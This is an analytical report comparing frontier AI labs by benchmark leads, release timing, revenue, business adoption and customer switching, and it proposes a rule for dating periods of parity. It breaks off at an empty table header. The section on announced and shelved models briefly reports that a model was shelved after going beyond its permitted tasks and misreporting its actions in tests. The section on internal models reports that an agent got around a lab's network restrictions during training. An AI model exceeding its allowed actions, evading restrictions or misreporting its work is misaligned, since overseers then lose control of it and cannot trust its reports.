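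The order in which testers publish scores can also mislead. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But Anthropic released its model on 9 November, a day before Google released its own, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Artificial Analysis had probably published Google's score first. If we go by release dates, Google never held the record, so there is no time-to-match to calculate.

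### Records that no rival has matched

If no rival has matched a record by the time the data end, an analyst knows only the shortest time a match could take. Leaving such records out makes rivals look too fast, because the records that take longest to match are the most likely to be unmatched when the data end. Counting them as matched on the last day of the data has a similar effect.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients outlive a study, and their usual solution, the Kaplan-Meier method, works here. Suppose rivals match three records after 20, 40 and 90 days, and a fourth is still unmatched after 60. At day 20, rivals match one of the four records, so 75 per cent remain unmatched. At day 40, they match one of the remaining three, which leaves two-thirds of 75 per cent, or 50 per cent. The fourth record counts as unmatched up to day 60 and then leaves the calculation.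 Excluding it from the start would lower the share still unmatched after day 40 to 33 per cent. The method assumes that rivals would match the unmatched records at the same rate as the others, which may be wrong if the newest leads are unusually large.

A revision can also close an open record retrospectively. The time to match GPT-5.5 Pro had been recorded as at least 54 days, but it became 47 days once Epoch AI's September scores put Claude Fable 5 ahead.

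Sometimes the data give only a maximum for the time a rival took to catch up. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with it for first place on the ECI by 23 October. Anthropic therefore caught up within 50 days, but the newsletter alone doesn't show exactly when.

### How far groups trail

The same calculation works for groups of labs. For each day up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated how much earlier the leading American model had been at the same level as the best Chinese model available that day. It treated scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

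For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3 in that edition of the data. That was below OpenAI's o3 (146.8) but above Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.0), which was released on 25 March, so the lag was four months. (Counting from the day o3 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro would give just over three months, but Epoch AI's stated minimum fits the longer figure.) No Chinese lab did noticeably better for the rest of the year, so the lag grew by a day each day and reached about nine months by the end of December. Averaging the lag over days therefore gives the most weight to the longest waits.

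A group of labs also takes longer to catch up than the first rival lab does. In the June 2026 data, xAI matched o3 after 84 days, while the first Chinese model to match it, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, came after 286 days. With a one-point tolerance, the first Chinese match would be DeepSeek-V3.2, after 229 days. The best Chinese model on each day represents all Chinese labs, so any single Chinese lab is at least as far behind as the group.

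For open-weight models, Epoch AI used a more lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the index's resampled refits. The average lag was then four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. If the open model's ordinary score had to be higher, the 2026 lag would be six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or nearly seven months at the recent trend of 14 points a year. That is closer to the six-month lag, so four months is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data.

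The choice of tests matters at least as much as the rule. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October to make private test sets or hidden answers 60 per cent of it, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model widened from three points to 12. Even the 12-point gap counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the open-weight lag at six to seven months.

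### How often labs improve their own scores

A lab can respond to a rival's record only when it has something better to release, so it helps to know how often labs improve. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) calculated this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to set the timing in a simulation of how benchmarks influence labs. They used Epoch AI's archive of scores from eight labs on 24 benchmarks. For each lab and benchmark, they averaged the number of months between the dates on which the lab beat its own previous best. For example, a lab that improved in January, April and June would have an average interval of two and a half months.

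They excluded four benchmarks. On three of them, frequent entries from model variants and outside users would have made labs seem to improve faster than they released models, and the fourth changes continuously. They kept three older benchmarks only up to the last time any lab set a new record, since later scores were close to the maximum. They also dropped any lab-benchmark pair with fewer than two improvements, which may make the labs look quicker because it removes cases where a lab improved once and then stopped improving.

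This left 93 pairs on 20 benchmarks, which Dave and colleagues sorted into seven types, such as coding and mathematics. The typical lab's median interval ranged from 2.5 months on reasoning tests to 3.3 months on the ECI. The labs themselves differ more than the types of test:

| Lab | Median months between improvements | Benchmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2.9 | 17 |
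| xAI | 3.0 | 8 |
| Google | 3.6 | 17 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 9 |

OpenAI's average interval is much longer than its median, at 4.4 months, because it went a long time between improvements on a few benchmarks. Meta's figure is less reliable than OpenAI's or Google's because Meta has scores on fewer benchmarks.

These intervals measure each lab only against its own past, so they can't establish parity. Two labs that both improve every three months may be level or two years apart. But the intervals show how soon a lab would probably have released something better even if its rivals had done nothing.

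### The "code red" of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red". According to press reports of the memo, he wanted them to focus on improving ChatGPT and was postponing advertising and several other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for launching that week.

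The timing alone doesn't contradict her. OpenAI had last raised its best ECI score with GPT-5 Pro on 7 October, 65 days before GPT-5.2. The median interval between such improvements by OpenAI is about 78 days in Dave and colleagues' data, so GPT-5.2 was only slightly early. If OpenAI improved exactly every 78 days and Google's launch fell at a random point in that cycle, OpenAI would have raised its best score again within 23 days of the launch about 29 per cent of the time, even without reacting to Google. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 28 days after GPT-5.1, but it left the same interval between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 the following spring.

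The memo is much better evidence of a reaction than the launch date. But training a large model takes months, so OpenAI cannot have developed most of GPT-5.2's ability in the ten days after the code red. At most, the code red helped OpenAI finish the model and launch it sooner.

Parity has to be judged by the scores, and on the figures available around the new year, GPT-5.2 had not quite caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. The memo and the launch date show that OpenAI reacted quickly, but not that the labs were level. If GPT-5.2 had scored 147 instead of nearly 154, OpenAI would have reacted just as fast and still been far behind. The quick launch does suggest that OpenAI already had a nearly finished model when Gemini 3 Pro came out. If so, Google's lead during those 23 days was probably smaller than the public scores implied.

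### Announced, restricted and shelved models

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so the record holder in early 2025 depends on which date an analyst uses.

| Period | Using o3's release date | Using o3's announcement date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 to 25 March 2025 | OpenAI (o1) | OpenAI (o3) |
| 25 March to 16 April 2025 | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | OpenAI (o3) |
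| From 16 April 2025 | OpenAI (o3) | OpenAI (o3) |

If o3 is dated from its announcement instead of its release, Google's 22 days in first place disappear, and OpenAI holds the record continuously for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025. The time xAI took to match o3 rises from 84 days to 201.

But dating o3 from its announcement in December assigns that version a score measured on the model released in April. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its puzzles, reported that the released o3 was a different model that used less computing power. The December version scored 76 per cent in its cheaper setting and 88 per cent in its more expensive one, while the released model scored 53 per cent at medium effort. The December results were impressive, but nobody knows what that version would have scored on the ECI. The release date is therefore safer for comparing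 products, though the announcement date is better for judging what rivals believed they had to beat.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also has two dates. Epoch AI's data to December 2025 give 25 March for its publication and 9 April for the release of the tested version. With the later date, Google held the record for only a week before o3's release, and matching o1 took 113 days instead of 98.

Restricted releases are harder to date because there may never be a public launch. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but Epoch AI's June table lists an early version without a date or a score, so the model does not affect the record. A score above 157.9 would have put Anthropic in first place in April, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. If the score had been above 161.3, the model would also have stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's turn as record holder would have begun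 about two months before Claude Fable 5. METR found that an early version could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which makes a score that high plausible, but a time horizon does not convert into an ECI score.

A restricted model isn't always stronger than the public one. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations, is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to TecAdmin. Leaving it out of a general ranking therefore loses little. But a comparison of models' cybersecurity abilities should include both Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, which is open only to approved customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS.

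OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, after tests in which it went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do and misreported its actions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so OpenAI's top line went 75 days without a release, from GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis had Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That lead might not have existed if OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, so part of OpenAI's apparent lag was due to a safety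 decision.

### The gap between internal and public models

No lab publishes a running record of its best internal model, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Epoch AI notes that the top closed labs sometimes withhold their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. OpenAI held back more than one model in September 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent that got around OpenAI's network restrictions during training that month ran on a different internal model from Astra, whose general ability is unknown.

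Public details occasionally put an upper limit on how long a lab could have held a finished model before release. Claude Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin, and a finished model can't be older than the latest material it was trained on. Anthropic therefore had the final version for at most a little over five months before releasing it on 9 November, and probably for much less, because training and testing took up part of that time.

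Holding models back changes the measured time to match only if the labs do it for different lengths of time:

Internal time to match = public time to match + leader's delay − rival's delay

Each delay runs from the day a model is ready to the day the lab releases it. If both labs wait two months, the delays cancel out. Suppose instead that Google released Gemini 3 Pro 60 days after it was ready, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after 30. The public time to match is 23 days, but the internal time, counted from when each model was ready, is 53. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.2 for 90 days, the internal time would be −7 days, meaning that OpenAI had its model ready a week before Google did. Either lab could therefore have been ahead internally, given the same launch dates.

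## Market share, usage and revenue

Customers can pay only for released models, so sales don't reflect the capability of models that labs are holding back. Sales can also differ between labs whose public models are equally capable. According to Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), the two labs' best public models were tied at about 174 on the ECI in late November 2026, but Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion. Commercial data are most useful for judging which lab could lose customers to which rival, and how soon, because test scores don't measure this.

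### Shares, run rates and the effective number of developers

A developer's market share can be its share of users, paying businesses, dollars or tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The same company can have a large share of one and a small share of another.

A run rate usually multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts a run rate of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month. When sales are growing quickly, the run rate is well above the past year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, but its run rate had passed $9 billion by January 2026.

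The effective number of developers measures how widely use is spread:

Effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Four developers with a quarter of the market each give an effective number of four. Unequal shares give a lower number, because squaring gives the largest shares more weight. Two made-up markets show why the number can't be used to date parity:

| Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number | Gap between first and second |
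|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25 and 25% | 0.375 | 2.67 | 25 points |
| 40, 40 and 20% | 0.360 | 2.78 | 0 |

The effective number, N, limits the leader's share. The sum of squared shares is at least the square of the leader's share and at most the leader's share itself, so the leader's share lies between 1/N and 1/√N. When N is 2.7, that range is 37 to 61 per cent, which is too wide to show whether a rival is level. When N is 25, the leader has at most 20 per cent, so its lead can't exceed 20 points.

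### Revenue from 2024 to late 2026

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about $6 billion | about $1 billion |
| July 2025 | not available | $4 billion |
| Around the new year of 2026 | about $20 billion | over $9 billion |
| February 2026 | not available | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | not available | $19 billion |
| April 2026 | not available | $30 billion |
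| May 2026 | not available | $47 billion |
| End of June 2026 | at most about $41 billion | not available |
| August 2026 | not available | over $65 billion |
| Late November 2026 | about $70 billion | $81 billion |

The figures for 2024 come from the companies' own statements. Anthropic's figures for July 2025 and January 2026 come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*; those for February to April from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*; the May figure from Fortune (2026); and the August figure from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's $20 billion is Sam Altman's forecast for the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

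OpenAI's June figure is an estimate. The company said that its run rate grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If the run rate was at most $70 billion at the end of September, it was at most about $41 billion at the end of June. Anthropic's run rate was $19 billion in March, below OpenAI's figure for the previous December, but reached $47 billion in May. On these figures, Anthropic drew level with OpenAI between March and the end of May 2026.

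Anthropic reported revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This provides a check on its run rates. If monthly revenue was a twelfth of the $30 billion run rate in April and of the $47 billion run rate in May, June revenue must have been about $5.1 billion. That is a run rate of about $62 billion, which is consistent with the August figure.

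OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. It told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026, or $2.9 billion a month on average, while a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month. Both figures can be right only if much of the growth came late in the year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it leads by far more on revenue for the year than on the November run rates. Comparisons often mix annual revenue and run rates. Asianet Newsable's table lists $20 billion as OpenAI's projected revenue for 2025, but the article calls the same amount annualized revenue at the end of that year.

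Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Futurum Group warns that the way Anthropic counts those sales makes its revenue hard to compare with that of other software companies. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $30. Anthropic reports gross revenue, so it would count $100, while a lab that reports net revenue would count $70.

The November gap of $11 billion is about 14 per cent of Anthropic's run rate, so a larger deduction would put OpenAI in front. Commentary from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, has suggested 25 to 30 per cent. A 25 per cent deduction would reduce Anthropic's run rate to about $61 billion. But the two labs are at parity with or without that deduction under the 80 per cent rule that Organski and Kugler applied to states. OpenAI has 86 per cent of Anthropic's unadjusted run rate, and Anthropic has 87 per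 cent of OpenAI's after the deduction.

### Consumers and businesses

The labs have never had similar numbers of consumer users. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable listed 800 million users for OpenAI and 20 million for Anthropic, a ratio of 40 to one. Google was much closer to OpenAI, having announced more than 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app that October. However, OpenAI usually counts weekly users, and a monthly count would also include people who use ChatGPT less often, so comparing the two companies' figures understates ChatGPT's lead. By late 2026, OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users.

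The gap is smaller among people who pay. According to The New Consumer, American card data from Consumer Edge showed that OpenAI had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March 2026, but that Claude customers spent considerably more each. If they had spent twice as much, OpenAI's lead in dollars would have been only two and a half to one. Even so, an Emarketer analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* in June 2026 did not consider Claude competitive as a consumer service.

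Businesses have moved much further towards Anthropic. Ramp, a corporate card company, publishes an index that tracks which AI developers its American customers pay. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts any payment during the month, so a firm that buys one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
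|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| September 2026 | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The April row comes from Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), which also gives the changes from March. The autumn figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* and from Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

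Many firms pay both companies, so these percentages are not shares of one market. Ramp found that 52 per cent of businesses that used either company used both. If that held in April, about 23 per cent of all businesses paid both labs, 12 per cent paid only Anthropic and 9 per cent paid only OpenAI. Anthropic's first lead therefore came from the fairly small group of firms that paid only one lab.

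Ramp has probably also revised its past figures. In May 2026, it reported that OpenAI's adoption had peaked at 36.8 per cent the previous December, but a later comparison by Freedom Bunker, also based on Ramp's index, puts OpenAI at 40.6 per cent in October 2025. Figures from different editions therefore can't safely be compared, and the date on which Anthropic overtook OpenAI may have changed too. Google's figure of 4.5 per cent in April is almost certainly too low, since many firms get Gemini as part of a Google Workspace subscription.

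A survey of large companies puts the change of leader earlier. By December 2025, Anthropic had 32 per cent of enterprise usage, OpenAI 25 and Google 20, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). OpenAI had held 50 per cent in 2023. The numbers appear to come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that surveys business buyers and has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution. The dates may also differ because the survey measures how much firms use each model, whereas Ramp counts how many firms pay. Anthropic could have led first among heavy users and only later by number of customers. Ramp and Anthropic also share several investors, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

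### Tokens and dollars

Raman and colleagues compared their Arena results with daily traffic for 408 models over 620 days on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of model developers, calculated from token shares, rose 2.7 times, and the effective number of models rose 2.4 times. Since the first number grew at least as fast as the second, the spread of usage can't be due simply to each lab offering more versions.

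A 2.7-fold increase in the effective number means that the sum of squared shares fell by 63 per cent. If the effective number had started at 2, for example, it would have ended at 5.4, and the leader's maximum possible share would have fallen from 71 to 43 per cent. The increase is good evidence of fragmentation, but it doesn't show whether the top two developers moved closer together.

Use extended beyond the very best models. The researchers could match 71 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic to a rating, and models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70 per cent of those matched tokens. A model 150 points behind would lose 70 per cent of its contests with the leader. Raman and colleagues caution that OpenRouter carries only part of total model use and that software, rather than the customer, chooses the model for some of its traffic.

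Cheap models also look more important when usage is measured in tokens rather than dollars. In September 2026, Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, found that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens but took only 14 per cent of spending, according to *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (Cawley, 2026). On average, a token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model. Cloutier and colleagues compare OpenAI with Fireworks, a smaller company that runs open models for its customers. By August 2026, Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

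### How quickly customers can leave

The best evidence on consumers comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Mark Egan and three co-authors, summarised in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). The working paper uses card records for 82 million Americans up to April 2026, when 2.9 per cent of them paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Depending on the provider, between 20 and 45 per cent of paying customers were still subscribed a year later, and switching rose around major model releases.

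If customers left at a steady rate, a lab with those retention figures would lose between 18 and 33 per cent of its subscribers in three months, about as long as the longest ECI leads since GPT-4. Some of them would stop paying altogether rather than move to a rival. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data. But CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, citing data from PNC Bank, reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier", though only about 2 per cent of American households pay for one. Both findings could be right if retention has improved from a low level.

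Business customers can move work to a rival AI lab without cancelling anything. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, and a metered customer that moves half its work immediately stops paying Anthropic for that half. Ramp found that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI vendor. Contracts seem to do little to prevent switching. Firms that had signed or seen such contracts told Kharazian that the deals are "not particularly restrictive" and that the labs often offer discounts to win them.

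### Does share follow capability?

OpenAI regained the ECI record from Google on 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2 Pro and held it for 180 days. Its adoption on Ramp peaked that month and had fallen by 4.5 points in April, when Anthropic overtook it. Adoption should have risen over the winter if businesses followed the record holder. A delay of more than four months between a new record and its effect on adoption could still explain the mismatch, but Anthropic had matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, so OpenAI had little lead left for businesses to respond to.

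Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp in April, 55 to 84 days later. The shift towards Anthropic had started well before the model's release, however. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard built on Ramp's data, tracks which lab companies choose when they buy AI for the first time. OpenAI's share of these new buyers fell from 77 to 68 per cent in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 set an ECI record, and was down to 32 per cent by February. Anthropic's share rose from 21 to 65 per cent over the same period.

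Programming probably explains much of this. Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, to the public in mid-2025, and the tool's run rate reached $1 billion within six months. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. A lab can therefore gain business customers through models that are better at programming, or through a better programming product, while another lab leads on general capability.

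The dashboard also illustrates why total share lags behind new buyers' choices. Suppose lab A has 70 customers and lab B has 30. Each month, three new customers choose B, two choose A, and nobody switches. B wins most new customers but needs 40 months to match A's total. Anthropic caught up much faster because existing customers switched or added a second supplier.

Spending can respond to a new model within weeks. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored about five points above Claude Opus 5 on the ECI. That month, spending on Anthropic's tokens by Ramp's customers fell by 13 per cent. OpenAI's adoption rate rose by 1.1 percentage points and Anthropic's by about a quarter of a point, though Anthropic kept its overall lead. The fall in spending may partly reflect lower prices, since spending on Ramp was flat that autumn while token volumes rose. In October, after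 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, its adoption rate rose by 1.1 percentage points and OpenAI's was unchanged.

Developers switch models even faster. Use of a new model on Vercel's gateway peaks within four weeks and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). Much of this switching is probably between models from the same lab, which doesn't change any lab's share.

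These delays are long compared with the leads, since rivals have typically matched an ECI record within about two to three months. If business adoption also takes two or three months to respond, most leads end before they have fully affected market share, and a lab's share at any moment reflects its performance over several rounds of releases. Share is therefore a poor guide to when one lab passed another.

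### When commercial data are the right measure

Managers and investors watch these numbers closely. In December 2025, Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year. On the headline figures, it did so in about five months. Also in December 2025, Altman declared a code red to protect ChatGPT. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the listing's biggest loser. OpenAI was then struggling to complete a funding round that it had already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion. A lab in that position may feel pressure to launch even if it matches its rivals on every test.

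Market shares can also stay apart long after capabilities have converged. OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 ECI points apart on 5 February 2026, yet the next month OpenAI still had five times as many paying consumers. Measured by consumer accounts, the two labs were not at parity at any point in the whole period. Based on what Kharazian heard from buyers, habit and bundling with other products, as with Gemini in Google Workspace, seem to explain such gaps better than contracts do.

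Revenue can also shift for reasons unrelated to models, because a few customers provide much of it. Among Ramp's businesses, 1 per cent account for 80 per cent of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share held in November, each was worth about $4 billion a year on average. If two of them had moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's run rate would have fallen to $73 billion and OpenAI's would have risen to $78 billion, reversing the order of the two labs.

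Commercial data may be better evidence of how much a lab minds losing than of how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues model this aversion to losing as enmity, which outsiders can't observe. A lab that bills mostly by use, and whose customers already have accounts with its main rival, could lose revenue within weeks of a better model appearing. A lab with hundreds of millions of habitual users has more time before it loses revenue, even if its lead on the tests is no larger.

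## Turning scores into dated periods

Capability scores are better than revenue for dating periods of parity, because the best available model changes only when a lab releases a new one, and release dates are public. Companies publish revenue too rarely to date parity to the week. Analysts still need a fixed rule for turning scores into periods, so that two people with the same data get the same dates.

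### A rule that others can repeat

The rule below needs an entry threshold, an exit threshold and a minimum length, all of which the analyst should choose before looking at the results.

1. On each date, take each lab's highest-scoring model released so far.
2. Subtract the second-best lab's score from the best lab's. The difference is the lead.
3. Start a parity period on the first day that the lead is below the entry threshold.
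4. End the period on the first day that the lead reaches the exit threshold, which is one ECI point higher.
5. Discard any period shorter than 28 days, unless it was still running when the data ended.

A period starts at one threshold and ends at another, just as a thermostat turns a heater on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one to avoid constant switching. With a single threshold of two points, a lead that moved from 1.9 to 2.1 and back would split one period into two, even though the change is smaller than the error in the scores.

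A recent lead can change by roughly one point when Epoch AI revises its index. Between the June 2026 data and the September edition, the median change across the 22 leads calculated below was 0.2 points. But the seven leads from December 2025 onwards all changed by 0.7 to 1.2 points, probably because the newest models had few test results in June.

The 28-day minimum is more arbitrary. A lab can hardly rearrange its testing in response to a week-long tie, but the data give no reason to choose 28 days over 21 or 40.

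### Why methods for dating recessions don't transfer directly

Economists have long used mechanical rules to date recessions. Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published the best-known one in 1971. Their program smooths a monthly series, such as industrial production, and finds peaks and troughs, which are months higher or lower than the five months on either side. It then makes them alternate, and removes phases shorter than five months and full cycles shorter than 15. Don Harding and Adrian Pagan adapted the method to quarterly data in 2002, comparing each quarter with the two on either side and requiring phases of at least two quarters and cycles of at least five.

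The rule for parity borrows the minimum length from these methods but does not search for turning points, because peaks and troughs show when a lead was growing or shrinking rather than when it was small. Applied to the unsmoothed leads below, Bry and Boschan's five-month comparison finds a trough of 0.9 points on 24 February 2025 and a peak of 3.4 points on 7 October. The months between them would therefore count as one long phase of a widening lead. But the lead stayed below three points between those dates, so for the study of close competition, those months were a single period of parity.

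Their minimum lengths are also too long for such a short record. The 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026 contain seven quarters, enough for only one full cycle under Harding and Pagan's rule. Analysts also need later data to confirm a turning point, so with the five-month comparison they couldn't confirm an April 2026 peak until September.

Another option is change-point detection, a group of statistical methods that look for dates on which the average of a series shifts. Because the lead stays constant between releases, 642 days of data contain only 22 values, and a program that treated the days as separate observations would find a "significant" break at almost every release.

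The 22 values, by contrast, are too few to establish even one break. The lead averaged 4.3 points over the five values before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and 2.1 points over the 17 values from then on. That fall of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 1.2. The evidence for a break would be borderline if the date had been chosen in advance, and it is weaker for a date picked by looking at the data. Neighbouring values also share a model, so they aren't independent.

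A threshold rule avoids these problems because it sorts dates by a stated definition instead of estimating anything. An analyst can test the rule by changing the definition, but it can't show that the labs entered a new competitive era on a particular day.

### Every lead from September 2024 to June 2026

The table applies the first two steps of the rule to Epoch AI's June data. It starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and ends on 16 June 2026, the release date of the newest model in the data. A new row begins whenever the lead or either of the two models that determine it changes.

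| From | Best lab and model | Second lab and model | Lead | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.56 | 12 |
| 24 Sep 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro (Sep) | 3.85 | 28 |
| 22 Oct 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct) | 2.22 | 50 |
| 11 Dec 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.40 | 6 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.58 | 34 |
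| 20 Jan 2025 | OpenAI, o1 | DeepSeek, R1 | 3.03 | 35 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | OpenAI, o1 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 29 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, o1 | 2.18 | 22 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 50 |
| 5 Jun 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun) | 0.93 | 5 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | OpenAI, o3-pro | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun) | 1.87 | 29 |
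| 9 Jul 2025 | OpenAI, o3-pro | xAI, Grok 4 | 0.94 | 29 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | xAI, Grok 4 | 2.90 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 | 3.38 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-5 Pro | 2.95 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 1.29 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.30 | 28 |
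| 5 Mar 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.36 | 42 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.60 | 7 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.98 | 35 |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.02 | 12 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0.29 | 7 |

Ten of the 21 changes came from a rival getting closer without taking first place, so a list of record holders misses them. Such a list shows OpenAI in front from September 2024 to March 2025, but OpenAI's lead over those six months fell from 6.6 points to 1.4, rose to 7.6 and fell again to 0.9.

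Some rows depend on the choice of release date. xAI announced Grok 3 mini on 19 February 2025, but Epoch AI dates the version it tested to 9 April. With the announcement date, xAI would have been 1.7 points behind OpenAI from 19 February, and the lead would have fallen below two points five days earlier than in the table. Dating OpenAI's o3 from its announcement in December 2024 would have a much larger effect, putting the lead above five points until 25 March 2025.

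### The calendar under four rules

The next table shows the results of the procedure with entry thresholds of two, three and five points. For comparison, it includes a rule with no exit threshold, which counts two labs as level whenever the 90 per cent intervals of their best models overlap. The final column applies the same rules to the scores in Epoch AI's September edition over the same 642 days.

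| Rule | Parity periods in the June data | Share of days, June data | Share of days, September data |
|---|---|---|---|
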